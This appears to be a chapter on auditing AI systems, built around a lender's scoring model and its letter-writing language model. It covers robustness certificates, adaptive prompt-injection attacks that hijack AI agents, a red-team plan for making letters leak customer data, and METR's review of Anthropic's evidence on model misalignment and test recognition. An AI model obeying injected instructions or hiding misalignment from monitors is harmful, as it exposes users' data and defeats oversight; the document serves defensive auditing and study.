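### Why a certified radius may say little about real threats

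The radius is a distance, so its practical meaning depends on how the lender scales the entries. Suppose one unit equals one standard deviation among the lender's applicants, which for monthly income is €1,200. If only income changes, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to about €770. The distance combines the changes in all the entries, so if ten entries change by the same scaled amount, each can change by only about 0.2 units, which for income is about €240.

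These limits are useful for honest mistakes. A dishonest applicant who earns €2,000 and claims €4,000 has moved 1.67 units, far outside the radius. The certificate does not cover changes of that size, so it cannot show whether the lie would work. It may also leave out some entries, such as whether the applicant missed a payment, because adding half a unit of random noise to a yes-or-no value makes no sense.

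For images, a small radius might cover faint speckles across the whole picture but not a sticker on a road sign. Distance is even less helpful for text, because adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker who types into the lender's free-text box can replace the whole text.

A certificate does not show that the answer is correct either, since smoothing can certify a wrong refusal as well as a right one.

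Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They point out that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can itself create a security risk because of what users then expect. An auditor can reduce that risk by stating the certified radius in units the reader understands, such as euros or pixels, and by naming plausible changes that fall outside it.

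### What 3,000 clean prompts show

For a language model, an auditor will usually have to rely on testing. Suppose the lender's supplier sends its model 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from those its customers normally send, and no reply reveals another person's data. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.1%, by the earlier calculation for samples without errors.

An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate is more reassuring when the system handles few requests. The lender sent 4,000 refusal letters in six months, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 4 bad letters. If the supplier handles a million requests a day, the same rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the supplier would need to test about three million prompts without a failure.

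The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how many failures the checker catches. If a program checks the 3,000 replies and misses one failure in five, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. An auditor can measure the program's miss rate by adding replies with known failures to the test.

These limits do not apply to an attacker, who searches for inputs that make the system fail. A failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary requests could occur every time for an attacker who has found the right wording.

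### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 has only a short clause on attacks, which suggests counting a model's wrong answers when its inputs change by up to a fixed maximum. This method suits images better than text. Developers often test a model against a fixed collection of known attacks, but real attackers watch how the system responds and try something else. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare fixed attacks with attacks that adapt in this way.

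The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, describes in its *Technical Blog* how it tested an AI agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent had to complete ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces while reading material in which the testers had hidden malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

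Holding back some tasks while developing an attack matters for the same reason as holding back some data when training a model. Testing on the held-back tasks showed that the attack worked on tasks for which nobody had adjusted it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, including automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one defence, which trains the model to resist malicious instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% under the adapted attacks.

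The human participants collectively succeeded in all of the selected scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. An auditor should therefore not accept an automated attack tool as a full replacement for skilled testers.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Several defences that did well on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had attacked the same three, with success rates of 71%, 76% and 96%. The experiments differ in their attackers and probably in other details, so neither result refutes the other. Together they show that an adaptive success rate measures a defence against a particular attacker, and that a different attacker may achieve a much higher rate.

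*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attempts to make a model reveal secrets. The attacks came from a program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

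The attacks were not a random sample, so the result does not show that the filter's failure rate is below 0.02%. It is still encouraging, because the filter does not depend on the model's judgement. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that the defences that survive tend to rely on things an attacker cannot easily manipulate, such as where a piece of text came from. The lender could use ordinary software to compare every name and account number in a letter with the applicant's own file.

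Public competitions can also provide evidence of robustness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed much more often than others. If the results had recorded only whether any attempt succeeded, all 13 models would have looked the same.

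In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Old attacks that worked on robust models are therefore more worth reusing, and an auditor who tests a system only with attacks that worked on a weak model will probably overestimate its robustness.

### What red teaming proves

Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. One confirmed success disproves a claim that the attack is impossible, but a failed attempt proves much less. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

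Nasr and colleagues, however, tested whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed attackers with plenty of computing power. The lender's auditor needs to know whether a plausible attacker would succeed, and few people would run days of computation to see a stranger's loan file. Nasr and colleagues accept that simple detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. A failed attack can therefore support a claim that the system resists attacks at a stated level of effort, similar to the attack-potential scores used in product security.

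Auditors also need success rates for each type of attack. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The rise to only 80% suggests that some tasks nearly always worked while others hardly ever did. An average doesn't show that difference, and it gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

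### Recording effort and deciding when to stop

A statement that "red teaming found no problems" has little value unless the reader knows how hard the team tried. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows what to record. It sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, including what the attacker may not change. The adaptive attacker gets up to 10 rounds of queries against each defended agent, and the benchmark specifies what the attacker sees after each round. In a separate test, the attacker reuses material developed against another agent and gets no queries.

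For an attack on the lender's letters, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make a letter reveal another customer's data |
| Knowledge | Public information, plus a description of the safeguards |
| Abilities | Can write in the free-text box; cannot change the prompt, the model or the database |
| Feedback | The text of each letter, within a minute |
| Effort | Two experienced testers for ten working days, with up to 5,000 submissions and €2,000 of computing |
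| Success | Another customer's name, number or financial details in a letter, confirmed by a person |
| Stopping rule | Ten days or 5,000 submissions, whichever comes first; a success does not end the test |
| Results to keep | Every submission and letter, the number of successes, and the submission at which the first success occurred |

The testers in this example know more than most attackers would. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers details of the defences. Their own success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95% when they assumed full knowledge of how it worked. The lender could run the test with and without these details, but if it can afford only one test, using the better-informed team gives a safer basis for a conclusion.

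The number of submissions needed for the first successful attack is useful because it shows how little effort the attack took. A leak on the fortieth submission is more worrying than one on the four-thousandth, although both appear in a summary as "one successful attack". If the testers stop at the first success, they can report how many submissions it took but not how many other weaknesses there are.

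The lender has to write down the stopping rule before the test begins. Otherwise it could plan ten days of attacks, find nothing in the first three and stop there. It could also repeat a small test until one run finds no failures and report only that run, which would make a faulty model look safe without falsifying any results. Suppose a model fails on 1% of random prompts. A test of 200 prompts has a 13% chance of finding no failures, but if the lender runs five such tests, the chance that at least one finds none is 51%.

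The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every test the lender started, including those it abandoned. Invoices from outside testers and logs from the test system can help show whether the list is complete.

### A survey of what auditors want

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit should contain. In their October 2026 study, they screened 2,890 records of academic work, kept 74 and derived the 43 requirements mentioned earlier. The 128 practitioners then rated each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and at least 71.9% of practitioners agreed with each requirement.

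The study measured opinion and, as Owotogbe and colleagues state, did not test whether audits that follow the requirements find more faults or reach better conclusions. The 81.2% is a share of ratings, so it does not mean that 81.2% of the practitioners endorsed the whole list. Many of the requirements are also easy to agree with. Few people would object to checking data quality, for example, which received 87.5%.

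The respondents were also unrepresentative. Only 8.3% of the people invited replied, 57% of those in the final sample were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The literature search required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", so it probably missed technical studies of robustness that lacked those terms. The list is a reasonable way to check an audit plan for omissions, but it is weak evidence about how well an audit would work.

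### Whether everyone should use the same threshold

Owotogbe and colleagues argue against using the same test, measure or threshold for every system. A test that suits one field may mislead in another, since operating conditions and the consequences of failure differ. Changes in 1% of results might be harmless in a film recommender but unacceptable in a program that calculates drug doses. Owotogbe and colleagues want standards to require a well-defined claim, a minimum of evidence and a justification for each choice, but to let the threshold depend on the context. ISO/IEC's draft takes a similar approach.

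Letting auditors choose their own thresholds could make their findings inconsistent. One auditor might test the lender's model with income changes of 2% and require 99% of decisions to stay the same, while another might test changes of 10% and require 95%. Both could report that the model is robust, but readers could not compare the results. The lender would also have a reason to hire whichever auditor set the easier test. This worry seems realistic, given how much the samples proposed by the 17 security assessors differed for the same scenario.

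Every audit needs a threshold, but it need not be the same for every system, which answers much of the objection. A financial regulator could set a minimum standard for consumer lending that specifies, for example, the size of income change to test and the share of decisions that must stay the same. Applicants and regulators would then be able to compare lenders with each other, which is the comparison they need. Of Owotogbe and colleagues' respondents, 82.8% also supported common measures where these exist.

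Testing against attacks needs a different kind of rule. If every auditor used the same published set of attacks, developers could train their models to resist those attacks, and the experiments with adaptive attackers show that this might give little protection. A regulator could instead set a minimum amount of testing, for example ten days' work by two experienced testers who know the safeguards. Developers could not then train their models against a known set of attacks, though results would still vary with the testers' skill.

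It is unclear whether such rules would make auditors more consistent. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing the scope they define, the evidence they request, the tests they choose and the conclusions they reach. A useful addition would be a group of auditors who receive the claim and the threshold in advance. If those auditors still disagreed, the cause would have to be their tests or their reading of the evidence, and a universal threshold would not resolve it.

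## Evidence that people are accountable for the system

A robustness test protects applicants only if somebody acts on a bad result. Suppose the lender requires 99% of decisions to stay the same after small changes in income, but a new version of its scoring model keeps only 97% the same. Somebody then has to stop the release or accept the risk in writing. The lender's organisation chart names the head of risk as the model's owner, but this is weak evidence of accountability because it only shows whom the lender meant to put in charge.

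The auditor has to establish that the head of risk had the duty to act, the information she needed and the power to change something, and that she used that information and power. If the test reports go to a folder that only engineers open, she has the duty but lacks the information. If the engineers can release a model without her approval, she lacks the power. She may also have all three but approve every request within a minute of receiving it, which suggests she isn't using the information.

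*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the same problem among people who review AI decisions. A reviewer can be formally "in the loop" but lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to oversee those decisions. The paper recommends explicitly testing whether reviewers can oversee them, instead of relying on the reviewers' presence.

### Records of people acting

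| Record | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | The risk in plain words, the name of the person who accepted it, and a date before the release |
| Approval | The version, the evidence the approver saw, and any requests the approver sent back |
| Override | The model's suggestion, the reviewer's decision and the reason |
| Complaint | Who answered it, whether the decision changed, and whether anyone looked for the same fault in other cases |
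| Incident report | When staff noticed the problem, who decided what to do, and how long that took |
| Corrective action | The cause, the fix, and a later test by someone who did not make the fix |

An auditor can learn more from the dates on an approval than from the signature. Suppose the head of risk accepted the risks of the current cut-off on 27 February, two days before it took effect. If the accuracy report attached to her acceptance is dated 3 March, she signed before the report existed. An approver who has never sent a request back may have received only good ones, so the auditor should read a few and judge whether a careful person would have approved them.

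The easiest way to confirm that someone has the power to stop a system is to find an occasion when they used it. In a loan-approval scenario in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision and can pause the system if it shows systemic bias. If the lender's head of risk has never paused anything, the auditor can ask her to stop the scoring model in a copy of the system and time how long she takes. She may find that she can't stop it herself because only one engineer has the necessary password.

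Interviews can show whether staff agree about who is responsible. Kim and colleagues' interview guide includes suitable questions, such as who takes accountability when something goes wrong and what would make a leader shut the system down. The auditor should ask the engineers, the reviewers and the head of risk these questions separately. If they name three different people, the responsibility chart is weak evidence of accountability.

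The auditor also needs to check closed corrective actions, because somebody may only have changed their status in a database. Suppose the lender discovered in April that its software filled missing payment histories with zeros, and closed the matter in May. In September, the auditor can cut the connection to the credit bureau again in a copy of the current system and check whether the software still fills in zeros. In an ordinary audit that didn't involve AI, the New York City Comptroller returned to a local business district after an earlier audit and found that it had not carried out all the recommendations and had new governance problems.

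### When reviewers agree with the model 99.5% of the time

Suppose the software shows the lender's reviewers a suggested decision for each application in the narrow band below the cut-off. In the first half of the year, they handled 2,000 of these applications and followed the suggestion in 1,990, or 99.5%. Reviewers who accepted suggestions without checking them could produce the same figure, so it doesn't prove the lender's claim that its model is good.

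| | Good model, careful review | Weaker model, empty review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong suggestions that reviewers overrode | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement with the model | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Wrong decisions that remained | 0 | 90 |

A higher override rate would not show that people can catch the AI's mistakes either. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. In one condition, participants were more reluctant to follow the AI than in another, but no better at recognising its mistakes. They overrode more of the wrong advice (43.8% compared with 35.4%), but also more of the correct advice (32.2% compared with 22.6%).

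The auditor can start with the time per case, which the lender's software probably records already. If a careful reviewer needs six minutes to read the payslips and bank statements, a median of 50 seconds suggests that most reviewers do not read them. A long time proves less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. The auditor should also check the caseload. In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable number of cases and to log each override with its reason.

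Average review times and override rates can hide differences in how reviewers handle suggested approvals and suggested refusals. On 31 March 2026, the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers thought the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated otherwise. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who studies the candidates a tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The lender's auditor should therefore calculate review times and override rates separately for suggested refusals.

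If the human review isn't meaningful, the lender may legally owe applicants in the narrow band the same safeguards as applicants its software refuses automatically. The ICO applies UK law, but the GDPR also restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to that restriction.

### How often people follow wrong advice

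Experiments give auditors good reason to doubt human review that almost always agrees with the AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The drop was smaller but still large among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

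In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants answered questions with the help of an AI's label. When the label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5% of the time. A control group without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors, although the AI did not necessarily cause all of the errors in the groups that used it.

Other experiments report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples, giving their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 cases, which corrected a mistake in 29 and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Under time pressure, such switches were no more common, but the experts' estimates were less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military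 Academy at West Point with one from the general public, and found that 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other followed wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The figures differ partly because they have different denominators. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the 66% is a share of only the cases in which it was wrong. An auditor who wants to know whether reviewers catch errors needs the second kind of figure.

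The design of the review screen may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. If the lender's reviewers can accept a suggestion with one click but must write a paragraph to override it, the form discourages overrides. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that imbalance and still give the auditor a log to read.

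### Planting errors in the reviewers' queue

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases with known errors and count how many they catch. The ICO suggests a similar test called mystery shopping, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

The lender's auditor could add 60 invented applications to the queue over six months. Nobody can know whether an invented applicant would have repaid, so reviewers must be able to establish the right answer to each planted error from the file alone. A payslip might show €1,800 a month where the application says €2,800, or a file might contain the credit bureau record of a different person with the same name. In both cases, the software's suggestion relies on the wrong entry, and a correct review would reverse the suggestion.

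The reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which applications are invented. Errors should be rare, because reviewers who find one in every third file will probably become more alert than usual. The lender must mark the invented cases in its records and keep them out of the training data for future models. The auditor, rather than the review team's manager, should choose the errors, and the lender should set the pass mark beforehand.

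Suppose the reviewers catch 9 of the 60, or 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 27%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, and all ten of their genuine overrides were right, the software made about 67 wrong suggestions in the first half of the year (10 divided by 0.15), and about 57 of them became wrong decisions. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone means the number of wrong suggestions could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 140, but any number in that range would refute the claim that the review works. If the reviewers had caught 54 of the 60, the same calculation would give about 11 wrong suggestions, with one left uncorrected. The lender could then reasonably say that its reviewers agree with the model because the model is usually right.

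The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers might notice every mismatched payslip and still miss a suggestion that is unreasonable for a subtler reason. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that does not require invented cases. Each reviewer records a decision before seeing the software's suggestion. For cases where the two disagree, the researchers calculate how often reviewers switch to the software's suggestion when it is right and when it is wrong. The lender could do this with old applications, using a panel of senior staff to decide the right answers.

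If reviewers miss many errors, the auditor should find out why before blaming them. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The lender's screen may not show the payslip next to the declared income, or the reviewers may never have learned to read a bureau record. The software may also ignore their overrides, so the auditor should trace several overrides to the letter and the loan account.

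*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that a reviewer can find an error in a general-purpose AI's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out independently, so careful review uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. This argument is persuasive for an AI agent that reads a complaint file and recommends an outcome. It is weaker for the language model's refusal letters, because the second program has already produced the list of reasons. If the lender shows that list beside the letter, the reviewer only has to compare the two.

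### Responsibility across several companies

Because the lender rents its language model, no single organisation chart covers the whole system. A responsibility matrix is a table that lists decisions or stages of work and the people involved in each. For the lender, part of it might look like this:

| Event | Does the work | Decides and answers for it | Must hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the scoring model | Lender's engineers | Head of risk | Reviewers |
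| Supplier replaces the language model | Supplier | Head of customer service, who can stop the letters | Engineers and reviewers |
| A letter reveals another customer's data | Engineers and supplier | Data protection manager | Head of risk |
| Reviewers miss too many planted errors | Review team's manager | Head of risk | Auditor |

Each row of the table should name one person who decides, because two people can each assume that the other has acted. The contract must match the table. In *AI Auditing*, a checklist written for the EU's data protection board, Galdon Clavell (2023) asks whether every contract specifies who is responsible for protecting personal data and whether anybody has audited those contracts.

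The auditor can test a row of the matrix by following a real event through it. For example, if the supplier replaced the language model on 9 March, the auditor looks for the notice, the person who received it and the decision to keep sending letters. If the notice went to an employee who left in January, nobody at the lender had the information, even though the matrix was correct.

The first part of Kim and colleagues' prototype for third-party assurance is a responsibility matrix. Its rows are six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Its columns are stages, from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it in use. The auditor and the organisation have to fill in the cells themselves, because responsibilities differ between systems. The prototype also contains the interview guide, a report template and a maturity matrix,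 which grades both the process and its results on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For monitoring, an organisation can reach the third level if it has a comprehensive monitoring system and has assigned and documented roles. For the top level, staff must also use the results regularly and interview users and affected people.

The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already abandoned, and seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. Several interviewees held more than one role, so the groups overlapped. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one person found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. An auditor should therefore ask for records made when the work was done and put dates beside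 the names in the matrix.

The interviews also revealed why the firm had built the tagging tool, information that a chart of roles would not have provided. One leader described pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer said that the team was "building something that no one was asking for".

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance gave mostly favourable opinions of the prototype. Some wanted changes for companies that use other firms' models, as the lender does for its letters. One such change was a separate role for the people who integrate the models. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

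These are early tests, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They used the first system to develop the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same system, so that test is not independent. They interviewed no affected people and collected no data on either system's performance. The study supports using the matrix and the questions to find gaps, but it does not show that using them makes organisations more accountable.

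### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a legal duty with little visible effect. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

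For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ among other employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, and had audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

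The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

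Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The law sets no limit on bias, but a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination. The published reports contained 386 ratios comparing groups' selection rates, and only nine fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold. In interviews for a companion study, some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits may therefore show less bias than the full set of audits would.

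Even a published audit may not cover how people use the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules require certain statistics but do not specify whether the auditor must examine only the tool or the whole hiring decision. An audit of the tool alone would not reveal whether managers reject every low-scoring candidate without reviewing them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These are not confirmed violations, but the gap is too large for a few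 borderline cases to explain. The department did not use the workbook it had for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, reported no known complaints to the department. If calls failed to get through as often then, the lack of complaints is not evidence that applicants were satisfied. The department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including those to improve complaint routing and interview employers.

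The lender could create the same uncertainty by deciding which of its tools an audit covers. The auditor should ask for a list of every automated tool that affects applicants, including those the lender considers out of scope. For each exclusion, the list should give the reason and name the person who approved it. The auditor can compare the list with payments to software suppliers to help check whether it is complete.

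## How access and independence limit what evidence can prove

An auditor can compare the lender's list of tools with its payments to suppliers only if the lender gives them access to its accounts. Every audit depends on such access, and on whether the auditor is free to report what they find.

Auditors can have three kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the system and look at the outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect its internals, such as a model's parameters. Outside-the-box access covers the documents, data and records related to the system.

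### What each kind of access can support

Suppose the lender gives the auditor black-box access through a test account, and the auditor uses it to repeat the income test. The result is good evidence about stability. It can also reveal faults outside the scoring model, because the applications pass through the whole decision software. But the auditor can't tell whether version 4.2 produced the answers or the lender connected the test account to something else.

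Black-box tests can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the scoring model has learned to treat applicants from one small town as bad risks, and one application in 20,000 comes from there. A random sample of 10,000 applications has a 61% chance of including no one from the town. Even if it includes one such applicant, a single refusal won't look odd.

With white-box access, the auditor can search the model file instead. If the scoring model consists of decision trees, a short program can list every branch that uses the postcode, including the rule about the town, however few people it affects. White-box access is therefore well suited to testing a claim that the model ignores a particular input. Nobody can read a large language model's parameters like this, but an auditor who has them can use the model's internal calculations to search for successful attacks, which is usually quicker than guessing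 from its replies.

The lender might also claim that it chose its 99% threshold before it saw any results. An auditor with outside-the-box access can verify this from dated versions of the test plan, but not from queries or the model's parameters. The test plan doesn't show how the system behaves, however.

The lender can grant all three kinds of access to its own scoring model, but not to a language model it rents, and it may have little power to negotiate for that access. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentinian financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. A customer in that position is unlikely to win inspection rights for its auditor.

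### Four levels of trust in the company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes a scale for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which might include the lender's supplier. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts from the company without checking. A Common Criteria level, by contrast, specifies the evidence for a product's stated claims.

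At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. For example, an auditor might test the model that writes the lender's letters and read the results of the supplier's own safety tests, but would have to trust that the supplier had not left out bad ones.

An AAL-2 audit relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company, so the auditor needs more non-public information. Depending on the scope, this could include details of the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. The auditor could then ask whether the company already uses a more capable model internally, but would still have to assume that the company was not trying to deceive them.

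At AAL-3, auditors make fewer assumptions and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. AAL-4 is the only level at which they can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as the baseline for every frontier developer, and think that those with the most advanced models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits to change that.

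Ruling out deception is hard because the auditor has to show that something does not exist. The supplier could open its records on every model it discloses and train another in a data centre it hasn't mentioned. To rule this out, the auditor would need an independent record of the supplier's computing, just as the credit bureau's invoice provides an independent count of the lender's applications. Getting such a record for a company with many data centres is still a research problem.

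Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI developers and would gain work from the proposal. However, the recommended baseline asks for no more than the best current practice.

### A conclusion METR accepted on evidence it found inadequate

A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it insufficient. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, claimed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which are models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

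Anthropic supports the rating with eight numbered claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training processes, and tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic says each argument shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than the claim itself.

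Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two checks would miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it one time in 25. But if both fail whenever the model recognises a test, they will miss the same models, and the second adds little. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

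METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

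These positions are compatible. An auditor who has read 25 correct letters may reasonably guess that nearly all the lender's letters are correct, but 25 letters are too few to show that 99% of them are. METR's reason for agreeing applies only to models of limited capability, so Anthropic would need better evidence for a much more capable successor.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this.

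The review is itself limited because it relied solely on the internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions.

In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that models automating research posed very low catastrophic risk. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

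The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

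Both versions can be true, but they leave different impressions. Similarly, if the lender counted 97 changed decisions out of 10,000 in a test, it could report that "fewer than 1%" changed.

### The terms for assessors inside a company

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publications, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports.

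In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's October review | METR staff inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic cannot veto it | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
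| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any part | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Employee-like access should make it easier for METR to follow an unexpected lead. An assessor with an agreed scope can follow a lead only within that scope, so readers of OpenAI's assessments need to know what each agreement leaves out. A delay in disclosure can also matter, because the company may have replaced the model before anyone outside learns of a fault. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

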